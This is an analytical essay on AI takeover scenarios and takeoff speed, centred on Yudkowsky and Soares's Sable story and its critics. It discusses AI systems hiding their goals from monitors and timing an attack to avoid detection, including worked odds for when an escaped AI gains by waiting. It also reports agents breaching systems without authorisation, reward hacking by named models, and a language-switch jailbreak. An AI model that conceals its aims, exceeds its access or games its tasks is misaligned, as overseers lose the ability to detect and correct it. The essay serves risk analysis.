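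Yudkowsky and Soares have kept the idea of a threshold in ability almost unchanged. They answer "Probably" to the question of whether AI will cross critical thresholds, and they still compare AI with a nuclear chain reaction and with the evolution of the human brain. They admit that they don't know where any such threshold lies. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger than today's, which is the step in size from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one, or a new design and ten years of research.

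They also note how quickly AI systems grow. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold growth is equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human between five and six times. Language models became far more useful as they grew, but none of these increases produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce such a leap, although a threshold might still lie at a larger size or depend on something else, such as memory.

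Sable crosses its threshold overnight, which Collier took as evidence that the story still depends on a sudden leap. A commenter on Harms's essay disagreed, arguing that Galvanic's three innovations are about as large as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that such advances often arrive together in one big training run. He still expected reality to be somewhat smoother than the book.

The authors now use thresholds mostly as a reason to act early. If AI might speed up suddenly, they argue, it would be a mistake to wait until it is slightly better than people at everything. They compare this to watching early humans discover fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the moon.

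Of the five claims, the one about rapid molecular manufacturing has changed least. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky estimated that an AI could get from protein design to molecular manufacturing in about a week. Sable also takes about a week, but only after humanity has lost control, so the machines play no part in the takeover, as Harms points out. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the technology of chapter 9 as "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible", though it calls each particular machine speculative.

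They make the case for such machines in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, mainly by pointing to living things. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day, and their ribosomes can assemble any protein from a set of instructions. The forces that hold proteins in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. The authors suggest that life uses such weak materials because small mutations can easily change them, and evolution, unlike an engineer, can only proceed by small changes. This is a good argument that much stronger self-copying machines are possible, but it doesn't establish that anyone could invent them in a week.

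Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for a fast takeover on thinking speed. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would fit about 190 years of thought into a week. They think experiments would slow it down, but probably not by much. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* describes ways to reduce the delay, such as running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel or building devices that run tests faster. These would shorten the work, but they don't establish that it would take a week rather than a year. Biologists whom Collier consulted doubted that even the bioengineering in such stories would succeed without many slow rounds of experiment.

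Sable's week is easier to believe than the one in the 2008 story, because Sable already controls robots, factories and laboratories and doesn't have to order proteins by post. In the faster plot that the authors call plausible, which leaves out chapter 8, the AI would have none of this equipment and would probably need more than a week.

### The durations compared

Sable's story is awkward to divide into a capability rise, a hidden buildup and a final attack. Its general ability climbs quickly on the first night and again at a breakthrough three years later, but hardly grows in between. The attack is hard to date because Sable does its greatest harm while still hidden, by releasing a virus that people blame on a researcher. If the attack starts with that release, the hidden buildup lasts five or six months. The attack then lasts six months if humanity lost when it stopped resisting automation,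 or about two and a half years if it lost only when Sable no longer needed people. If the attack starts only when Sable stops hiding, the buildup lasts about three years.

| Scenario | Capability rise | Hidden buildup | Final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI of 2008, usual version | Hours to weeks | About a week | No figure; by implication very short |
| Seed AI of 2008, two-year version | Two years | Up to two years, during the rise | No figure; by implication very short |
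| Yudkowsky's statements of 2021–2022 | No figure | No figure, but long enough for microbes to spread worldwide | Seconds |
| Gwern's Clippy (2022) | About a week | About five days, during the rise | Less than a month |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nine months | Nearly three years, starting during the rise | Hours for most people |
| Sable, as written | About three years, with almost all the gain at the two ends | Five or six months before the virus | Six months to two and a half years, disguised as a pandemic |
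| Sable, with the direct leap its authors call plausible | No figure; very fast | No figure | No figure; molecular machines after about a week of experiments |

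## How does the AI stay hidden, and for how long?

Sable spends up to three years in hiding, while the seed AI of 2008 needs about a week. An AI that can finish in days hardly has to hide, because developers who find a strange entry in Friday's logs on Monday are already too late. An AI that takes months must hide its purposes every day from its developers, its customers, rival companies and security services. The newer stories therefore work only if people fail to notice, or notice and do nothing.

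### Speed against secrecy

Waiting lets an AI prepare, but every extra month also gives people another chance to find it. Suppose an escaped AI has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks at once, 90% if it prepares for a year and 99% if it prepares for three years. Suppose also that anyone who discovers it before the attack shuts it down for good. Its overall chance of winning depends on how likely people are to discover it in any one month.

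| Chance of discovery each month | Attack at once | Wait one year | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 89% | 95% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 5% | 60% | 49% | 16% |

The AI does best to wait three years if the monthly risk of discovery is 0.1%, one year if it is 1%, and not at all if it is 5%. The seed AI of the 2000s does not have to make this choice. If it needs only five days to prepare, even a 5% monthly risk gives people less than a 1% chance of finding it in time.

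Gwern's Clippy makes this calculation with bad information and hurries because it wrongly fears that somebody has noticed its escape. The Institute of Art and Ideas article *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a machine that doesn't age can plan over longer periods than any human would consider, so it might prefer to hold back and stay hidden rather than strike quickly. But small risks add up over decades. If the risk of detection is 0.1% a month, there is about a 30% chance that somebody finds the AI within thirty years, and somebody else may build a rival in the meantime. Waiting that long makes sense only for an AI that is almost impossible to detect, or one that people couldn't stop even if they found it.

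The monthly risk would also rise if the AI stole computers or hired helpers, and fall if it won the trust of the people who watch for trouble. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* can wait until 2030 because it has won that trust.

### Concealment before Sable

Takeover scenarios included long concealment well before the 2020s. In Bostrom's 2014 scenario, the AI first prepares covertly. It then acts openly, in a phase that *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, calls "overt implementation". The AI may begin this phase by killing the people who could oppose it.

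Bostrom's AI starts hiding only after its intelligence explosion. By then it may have what he calls superpowers, which are abilities in fields such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with several of these should find it fairly easy to keep a secret. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable and AI 2027's Agent-4 start hiding earlier, when they are much weaker. Sable doesn't yet understand its own mind, and Agent-4 is better than people at AI research but not at everything. Hiding is therefore harder for them than for Bostrom's AI, and their success depends more on bad luck or bad judgement among the people around them.

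Bostrom also explained why good behaviour would be little evidence of an AI's goals. A weak AI that wants power has good reason to cooperate, and it cooperates better as it gets cleverer because it understands more about what its makers want to see. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". The AI need not have planned this from the beginning. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy does so for years by being helpful. Then it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can interfere. In another, an AI that expects its makers to replace it with a system that has similar goals deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way. The engineers think they have learned something and trust the next system more.

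This argument applies to an AI that has lasting goals and understands its own situation. It can't show that any particular well-behaved system is pretending, because an honest AI and a patient dishonest one would behave the same way until the dishonest one began its takeover.

Yudkowsky had already assumed some concealment in 2008, when he told Hanson that a socially skilled AI could explain away its orders to laboratories with excuses or bribes. That deception had to last about a week. When he said that two years of secrecy was hardly unheard-of, he meant people keeping a project secure, not an AI deceiving the people who run it. By 2021 he argued more generally that an AI has reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. If so, there may be little to discover while its abilities grow, however long that takes.

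### What keeps Sable and Agent-4 hidden

Sable hides its ability, its thoughts and its part in events. It withholds its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and its thoughts are hard to read because it mostly reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers. AI in Context had the AI in its video think in ordinary language, partly because today's most powerful models don't reason as the book's Sable does, though they plausibly could within a few years.

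Thinking in words wouldn't automatically expose an AI. The book estimates that if each vector of Sable's reasoning on its first night were one word, a thousand people reading sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen years to read it all. Galvanic would have to rely on other programs to search the text. But people could still go back to a written record months later, when they had a reason to look. Unreadable reasoning leaves no record they could read, which matters more in a takeover that lasts three years than in one that lasts a week.

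Sable hides its role by working through people who don't know whom they are working for. A freelancer gets paid by a client, a lonely person makes a friend online, and a middleman has robots delivered to a barn. None of them sees enough to suspect a plan. The pandemic is public, but people blame it on a researcher. Sable therefore doesn't have to hide its actions, as long as nobody connects them with an AI.

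Agent-4 has less to hide in *AI 2027*. It runs on its own company's chips and does tasks the company gave it, so only its intentions are secret. But some of the people best qualified to catch it are watching it, and they find evidence against it within weeks. The company keeps using it anyway, and from then on the takeover depends more on trust than on secrecy.

The company's own confidentiality also helps the AI stay hidden. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, describes a case in which AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy. Outsiders would see little of the progress until companies released their systems. An AI in that position would have to deceive only the few people who work with it.

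### Two incidents from 2026

An attack by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, gives some idea of how long unauthorised actions can go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). But Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, reported that the first signs dated from May and that OpenAI missed their significance in early July.

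The other incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released by the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days after that, on 10 September, and agency staff read the email the next day. The Australian government had not noticed the breach until then. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

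An agent's unauthorised actions can stay unnoticed by its developer for nearly two months and by its target for nearly three. Those periods are shorter than the five or six months Sable has before the virus, but far longer than the seed AI of 2008 would need.

It doesn't follow that an AI could keep up a takeover plan for that long. The agent was looking for government spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had established ongoing access. A single action early one morning is much easier to overlook than months of theft, recruitment and construction, which leave new traces every day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't carrying out a long plan either. Washenko attributes that attack to persistence on a task and to reward hacking (scoring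 well in an unintended way), and doesn't regard it as a sign of imminent takeover.

It isn't very reassuring that people eventually found both incidents. OpenAI discovered the June access only because the July attack led it to review earlier activity, a search that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Without that attack, the Medicare incident might have stayed unknown for much longer. We can't work out from the known cases what share of incidents people catch, because the undiscovered ones aren't counted. OpenAI could do this review because the agents had run on its own systems, where it had records to search. A company that suspected Agent-4 could do the same, but Galvanic has no records of what Sable does on stolen chips.

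### Noticing and acting

The obvious objection to the newer stories is that an AI is unlikely to keep its plans secret for months across many copies, companies and countries. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes an easy catch, in which a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Collier argued in her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a gradual rise in capability would give people "plenty of chances to catch them in the act".

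Having many copies seems to make it harder for the AI to stay hidden. If each of a thousand copies independently had a 0.1% chance of giving itself away in a given month, the chance that at least one did so would be 63% within a month and 95% within three. Catching one copy doesn't necessarily expose the plan, since a bank that discovers an AI committing fraud will probably suspect a human criminal or a faulty product. But the copies' risks aren't really independent. Once investigators understood one case correctly, they would know what to look for in the others, much as the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI back to the Medicare portal.

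Harms, the MIRI researcher who answered Collier, wrote in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that he knows of nobody who expects people to have no chance to notice warning signs. He thinks developers already see "a steady trickle of red flags", but that these aren't blatant enough to make most of them change course. He also quotes the book's passage on what might happen if the company caught its AI. Officials argue in a president's office and perhaps the cautious side wins, but more reckless people later run a copy that foreign spies have stolen.

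People in these stories often fail to act on a warning. OpenBrain's committee votes to keep using Agent-4 despite the evidence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the American government might respond to AI threats, includes a takeover story in which a company's safety team comes into conflict with its leaders. So in the invented case of the escaped AI, the monthly risk has to be the chance that people both notice the AI and stop it. If they have a 5% chance of finding evidence each month but act on only one discovery in five, the monthly risk falls to 1% and the AI can wait a year. If they act on one in fifty, it can wait three years.

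The incidents of 2026 partly support what Harms wrote in 2025. Signs from May did not prevent an attack in July. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access for about four weeks before it told the Australian government, through an email address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after that. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

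People did react once the news reached them. The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained a stronger case for passing an AI safety law in 2027. This is more than Harms's "trickle" would suggest, but no one had to give up anything they depended on. The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether to stop using its best system while a rival is two months behind. Neither incident shows how people would choose in that position.

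Harms raises another possibility that would leave people with fewer warnings. An AI that clearly can't take over the world might never consider it, because the thought wouldn't help it achieve its goals. The first AI to scheme seriously might then be the first one able to succeed. Harms thinks this is hard to judge, and has heard people argue both sides. If the idea is right, studying weaker systems for signs of deception would find nothing, because none of them would be hiding anything.

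The value of a warning also depends on when it comes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* says the best time to intervene is before an intelligence explosion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it. Governments could make laboratories screen DNA orders and could improve internet security, but a superintelligence would find a route that nobody was watching, perhaps by founding its own religion.

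That argument is much weaker against Sable as the book describes it. For nearly three years Sable isn't a superintelligence. It can't reach some military laboratories, and it needs people to keep the power stations running. At least in the months before the virus, a government that understood what it was seeing could still have done something about it.

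## Which speed claims does the argument still depend on?

A government that understood Sable in time could perhaps have stopped it, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people can count on a second chance. They write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," and the current dispute about speed is mostly about whether that is true. The claim is almost obviously true if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable over a weekend, but it is much less clear if the rise takes years and people can practise on many weaker AIs first.

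### The one-chance argument

The argument has four premises:

1. If AI development continues, somebody will eventually build an AI that is able to take over the world.
2. The first such AI will be a critical try, the first occasion on which an AI could take over if its goals are wrong.
3. What people have learned from weaker systems by then won't be enough for them to get its goals right.
4. If they get its goals wrong, they can't undo the mistake.

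In a separate argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that power would be useful to an AI with almost any goals, so they expect wrong goals to lead to a takeover. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose summary of their book appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, compares the task to coaching a teenager to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first try.

The claim that somebody will build an AI able to take over doesn't depend on speed, since slow progress also gets there if nobody stops it. There will also be a first AI of this kind whether the rise takes a week or fifty years, although after a slow rise nobody may be able to tell which AI it was. Speed matters much more to how well people prepare. In a foom they go almost directly from AIs like today's to one that could take over, whereas in a ten-year rise they can study the intermediate systems. Speed also affects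 whether people can undo a mistake. They have time to recover from a bad start against an AI that needs ten years to win a war, like Tern in the long war, but not against one that kills everybody within the same second.

### Collier's review and Harms's reply

Collier's review in *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible*, argues that the one-chance claim rests on a hidden assumption, because having a single attempt is hopeless only if today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. A fast takeoff might make them that different. But if progress is slow and continuous, "or even relatively fast and continuous", she thinks people will have more than one shot. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences, in its introduction. She also notes that Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot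 and Einstein's, but they have spent plenty of time there.

An earlier version of the review went further and called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". A claim is load-bearing if an argument's conclusion doesn't follow without it, or follows with much less confidence. Harms replied by going through Wildeford's summary point by point. He thinks that, at any speed, superintelligence is possible, nobody understands the minds that training produces, training can't reliably make an AI nice, and almost any AI would want power. He accepted that slow progress might give people time to learn how to control what they don't yet understand, so speed could still matter for the remaining claim, about having only one chance.

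There he used the example of an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and much relevant experience, but they still get only one attempt, because a failure would be global, lethal and permanent. So people can have only one chance even when their earlier work is useful. Harms thinks Yudkowsky considers present research insufficient, and that Collier was wrong to say he considers it irrelevant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Harms in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wrote that the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom".

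Christiano had already separated these two ideas. He agrees that people have to get alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) right on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn anything about it beforehand from experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

The asteroid argument shows only that failure would be final, so the pessimistic case must also show that failure is likely. That depends on how good the preparation is. Engineers with enough relevant experience do sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a probe called DART into a small asteroid to change its orbit.

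Harms agreed that preparation helps. He compared it to fighting weak enemies in a role-playing game to become strong enough for the final boss. But he didn't count those fights as attempts to beat the boss. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful but will still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

### Whether the case needs a discontinuity

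In the comments, Collier conceded that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. She withdrew the claim about foom but kept a narrower one, that the book's story makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and earlier systems. The review now refers to fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, and includes Yudkowsky's denial that his arguments depend on fast takeoff.

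Her main evidence is Sable's first night, when it slips past its makers' alarms and forms a plan to escape, which no earlier AI in the story could do. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano, similarly thinks the authors imagine a single AI that becomes frightening too fast for anyone to notice, and says he has never fully understood why they do.

Some of Harms's readers disputed this account of the story. The book mentions that AI models had thoughts about avoiding retraining as early as 2024, so Sable's wish to escape is nothing new. Sable's ability to reason in vectors came from Galvanic's engineers. On this reading, the night differs from earlier ones only because Sable is clever enough for its plan to work, and that has to happen at some point in any story where an AI escapes.

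Collier replied that if Sable only does more of what AIs in 2024 and 2025 already did, studying those AIs should help people contain it, and that if studying them doesn't help, something must have changed sharply.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that safeguards can fail suddenly even when an AI improves smoothly. Suppose a company trains an alarm to go off when its AI thinks about gods throwing lightning bolts. The alarm may work in both English and Spanish, but miss everything once the AI starts to think about storms in terms of electricity and air pressure. They also give a real case, in which companies trained their chatbots in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese helped to get around the training. One reader thought an AI that reasons in plain English could escape its overseer in the same way.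 If it developed a sense of irony, an overseer without one might go on taking its thoughts literally.

A discontinuity of this kind can come from a small, smooth change, as when a nuclear pile goes critical, without foom or a jump in ability. But it does require either that the safeguards break at about the point where the AI becomes able to take over, or that people don't notice when they break.

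Collier was unconvinced. The book contrasts the AI's "deep capabilities" with the "shallow tricks" that restrain it, and she remarked that anything described as shallow is bound to lose to something described as deep. Whether a safeguard holds depends on the safeguard and the AI. Her criticism is fair, and the Portuguese example supports her view nearly as well as it supports the book's. It shows that a fix may not carry over to a slightly different situation, but ordinary users discovered the gap in a system too weak to do much harm, which is how she expects people to learn.

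They also disagreed about why present AIs still misbehave. Collier suspected that companies could solve most of the known problems but don't give them priority. Another commenter offered reward hacking as a counterexample. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 all sometimes cheated on tasks, which caused real problems for customers. The companies knew about the cheating before release and couldn't fix it in time, though the commenter said the problem had since eased and didn't think it proved alignment extremely hard. Neither explanation is very comforting. Even if Collier is right, companies that neglect solvable problems when little is at stake may also neglect them when the stakes are higher.

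### No single system to get right

In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Matthew Barnett defended the view that the argument does depend on foom. He reasoned that if a project could almost at once become able to take over the world, any mistake in the AI's goals would be permanent, because the AI would already be too powerful to stop or change. Without foom, Barnett expects control of the world to pass to AIs gradually, through one wave of systems after another. No single release would have to be perfect, because companies would see what went wrong and fix it in the next version.

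He gave the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in 2023 for trying to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier noted that such open hostility is now very rare, even though ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users when she wrote.

Barnett also compared AI to a technology for genetically enhancing humans. Each generation would be a little cleverer and healthier than the last, and would hold a little more of the world's wealth and powerful jobs. Enhanced people could eventually seize power by force if they worked together, but Barnett thinks they would more probably keep rising through ordinary business and politics. Nobody could identify the first "superhuman", or a moment when humanity had to get the design right.

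The incidents of 2026 partly fit this pattern, since OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents weren't hiding a plan to take over. Trial and error works best on faults people can see, and an AI that behaves well until it can win would show no faults to correct before then.

Another reader replied to Barnett that a try is critical if people would lose control of the world by failing it, whether or not there is a single superintelligence. On this definition, the one-chance argument would fail if people could contain every failure at every level of AI ability, because no try would then be critical. It would also fail if weaker AIs and better institutions prepared people so well that they could reasonably be expected to succeed at a critical try the first time.

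In Barnett's own picture the AIs do end up in control, so it doesn't fit either of these neatly. His comparison with genetic enhancement ends with the enhanced people in charge, and by then ordinary people couldn't take power back if they disliked the result. Correction still becomes impossible at some point, even if nobody could name the date. A gradual rise gives people more practice before that point, and many systems, rather than one, would probably have to go wrong.

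### Losing control gradually

People could also pass that point without any AI attacking them. Suppose a country lets AIs run one more public service each year, beginning with its power grid. In any given year, it could easily reverse the latest change. After fifteen years, it can no longer go back, because hardly anyone remembers how to run the grid without AI, its rivals have made the same changes, and switching the systems off would leave hospitals without power.

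One of Barnett's critics thought something like this was already happening. Other commenters on Harms's essay were debating the cost of halting AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. One estimated that more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depended on AI, and guessed that AI investment accounted for perhaps a fifth of American economic growth. Barnett's critic doubted that much of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier, and asked whether cost would be a stronger or weaker objection to stopping in another five. He thought competition would by default carry a gradual transition past the point of no return without a clear alarm. In *AI 2027*, similarly, people lose their last plausible chance of control two and a half years before the AIs kill them.

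A second argument is that people will stop supervising AIs once their involvement makes decisions worse. For a while, human players working with chess computers could beat computers playing alone, but later the humans only introduced mistakes. A commenter expected the same to happen wherever humans oversee AIs that oversee other AIs, until people removed themselves from the top of the chain.

An AI with carefully tested goals may also be slower or more expensive than one without them, a disadvantage researchers call the alignment tax. If so, the less careful version may attract more customers or win wars. Correcting the errors in some systems isn't enough if the uncorrected ones outcompete them.

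All three arguments work without foom, and they make it plausible that a slow transition could also end badly and irreversibly. But they depend on people continuing to choose what is convenient or competitive, and people sometimes choose otherwise. Collier made much the same point about *AI 2027*, where humanity fails for believable human reasons and could have acted differently. She doesn't think any fixed level of intelligence would let an AI take over the world, because that also depends on how people and other AIs respond. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't defeat everyone.

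A gradual rise also replaces one large risk with a series of smaller ones. If twenty successive generations of AI each had a 2% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance that at least one did would be about 33%. If people learned enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, the total would be about 4%. Barnett's optimism is therefore justified only if the corrections make a permanent loss of control less likely.

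### A different world by then

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition in the book's thesis. The thesis, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, is that everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and recommends the book to general readers, is sympathetic to something like this conditional claim but doesn't think it establishes the unconditional one in the title.

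Shlegeris sees two ways to get from one to the other. The authors could hold that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it will come very soon or because weaker AIs will change little before then. He argued this himself until he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. Or they could accept that the world will be very different but hold that the differences won't help. He thinks they rely on the second claim, because they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive, and he thinks the book barely defends it.

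His distinction also explains how the argument changed when its claims about speed softened. In 2021 Yudkowsky still expected no economic warning, so people would face superintelligence with roughly their present knowledge. If the rise to superintelligence may take years, the argument needs another reason to expect that people will be just as unprepared when it arrives.

Shlegeris expects researchers to be better prepared, because powerful AIs may have been in use for some time and researchers will be much more used to AIs that do unintended things with visibly bad results. Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the book leaves room for humanity to find a better course, and only denies that this will happen soon or by default. Shlegeris also thinks that AIs well short of superintelligence could be dangerous, and that people might hand control to them deliberately or by accident. This counts against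 his optimism, because the point of no return would then come sooner, after less practice.

The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar conclusion in his review. He thinks sudden large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, though he expects that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence within months or years. He criticizes the book for skipping what he considers the crucial period between present models and a vastly superior intelligence. In his view, people will first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align or control the next one, and so on.

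This plan depends on the early AIs in the chain, because one that conceals its goals is well placed to pass them on, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. The plan also needs enough time at each step. MacAskill's best guess is that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one, so people would have a third to a fifth of the time they have now to study each advance. AI workers might make up for the lost time, if people could trust them. MacAskill calls the expected acceleration the key challenge and wants to slow it down.

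Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, told MacAskill, as Harms had told Collier, that present work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anybody could be so confident of that. The work would include whatever near-human AIs contributed, as well as any extra time people gained by keeping untrustworthy AIs under control or making deals with them. Another participant asked how MacAskill could be confident that it would be enough.

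A third reader objected that nobody can test an AI in the situations that matter. A company can simulate thousands of situations, but it can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world. This is the best reason to think that lessons from weaker systems might not carry over, though it doesn't prove that they won't. Shlegeris has pointed out that if new problems appear only once an AI can take over, it matters whether researchers could have found them in weaker models by looking harder.

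### What each side would have to show

The argument still depends on there being a point after which failure is irreversible, and on that point coming before people have learned enough. It no longer depends on several claims from the 2000s. It doesn't require a rise to superintelligence within hours or weeks, or an AI that improves itself early, since neither happens with Sable until it has won. It doesn't require a single dominant AI either, because many AIs together could also take control that people can't recover.

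Speed still matters here because it determines how much time people have to learn. Suppose that with today's knowledge they would have a 90% chance of failing the critical try. Suppose also that they build and study a new, weaker AI every three months, and that each round removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table shows their chance of failing when the critical try comes.

| Share of remaining risk removed per round | Rise within days (no rounds) | Rise over two years (8 rounds) | Rise over ten years (40 rounds) |
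|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 15% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 86% | 74% |

How quickly people learn makes no difference if an AI's rise takes days, so the stories of the 2000s didn't have to settle how quickly they would. If the rise takes years, the result depends mainly on how much people learn from each round. Barnett and MacAskill in effect claim that people learn a lot, while Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that they learn very little about the one case that matters.

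Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that lessons from weaker AIs won't be enough, even with years of practice and help from AIs. Good evidence would be a safeguard that held through several generations of AI and then failed in the next, for a reason nobody could have found in the earlier ones. If researchers kept seeing such failures in systems too weak to take over, they would have good grounds to expect one in the first system that could. Other failed safeguards aren't enough, because people learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares could also give a convincing reason why the most dangerous behaviour should appear only once an AI is strong enough to take over. Harms suggests a possible reason, that a weak AI wouldn't bother to think about a takeover, but he isn't sure of it.

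The gradualists would have to show that lessons carry over from one generation of AI to the next. They could do this if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted that a safeguard tested on one AI would hold in a more capable successor, including when the successor was trying to get round it. Sydney's disappearance is weak evidence for this, because nobody thinks Sydney was hiding.

They would also have to show that people will use the time. One of Harms's readers described a Redwood Research plan to improve AI until it speeds up research thirtyfold, then stop improving it until somebody has solved alignment. The plan needs a company or government that is willing to stop when its AI is most useful. OpenBrain's committee voted to continue, and a slow rise doesn't protect anybody if everyone involved does the same.

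How much each side has to prove depends on the conclusion it wants. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that an AI's attack might fail and that people could then fight back. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Marcus is wrong, but also that the objection doesn't affect whether anybody should build such an AI, as long as the AI has a large chance of winning. Harms accepts that the book doesn't prove that everyone will certainly die, and Collier wrote that she would agree with a book that called the chance unacceptably high. Yudkowsky and Soares can justify waiting just by showing that nobody yet knows which row of the table is right, but to justify the title they have to show that people will learn as little as the bottom row assumes.

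## Did the estimate of the overall risk change?

Yudkowsky became more worried after he stopped insisting that AI's rise would take only weeks or hours, even though people can learn more during a slower rise. His few statements about humanity's chances go from roughly even, at some time before 2022, to almost hopeless. Soares has given more estimates of the risk, and they have been high throughout.

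People often call such a figure "p(doom)", but they use the term for different quantities. Some mean the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Others mean the overall chance, which also accounts for the possibility that governments forbid it or that researchers find much better methods first. If the conditional chance is 95%, and there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, the overall chance from this route is 57%. A successful campaign for a ban would lower the overall chance but not the conditional one.

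### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe in the texts of the 2000s that set out the seed-AI argument. The nearest thing to one is a recollection in his post "Death with Dignity" (1 April 2022). He wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival "seemed more around the 50% range", because extra effort changes the outcome most when the chances are close to even. He didn't say when that was.

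By the time Yudkowsky wrote the post, he thought survival was "unattainable". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke", but his pessimism was serious. A comment that he and Soares both endorsed confirmed that the largest group among MIRI's research leaders thought humanity's chance of success was very low.

In a post, Yudkowsky proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, measured by how much they improve the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% counts as much as going from 0.01% to 0.02%. He wrote that doubling the real chance would take it "from 0% to 0%". Read literally, this puts the chance below 0.25%, since it would still round to zero after doubling. But Yudkowsky has since denied that the post gave an absolute number, in an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky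 on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

Soares was more exact in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He gave an 85% chance that building highly capable, strategically aware AI would become feasible by 2070, a 95% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than ones that only look safe, and a 95% chance that the unsafe ones would take power from humanity. These multiply to 77%, which he thought a bit too low. The last two alone multiply to 90%, so most of his remaining hope was that such AI would arrive later. He told Carlsmith he would give much better odds if it came after 2070.

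A year later, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90%. This overall estimate allowed for the possibility that people would avoid the problem altogether, for instance by learning to copy human brains into computers first.

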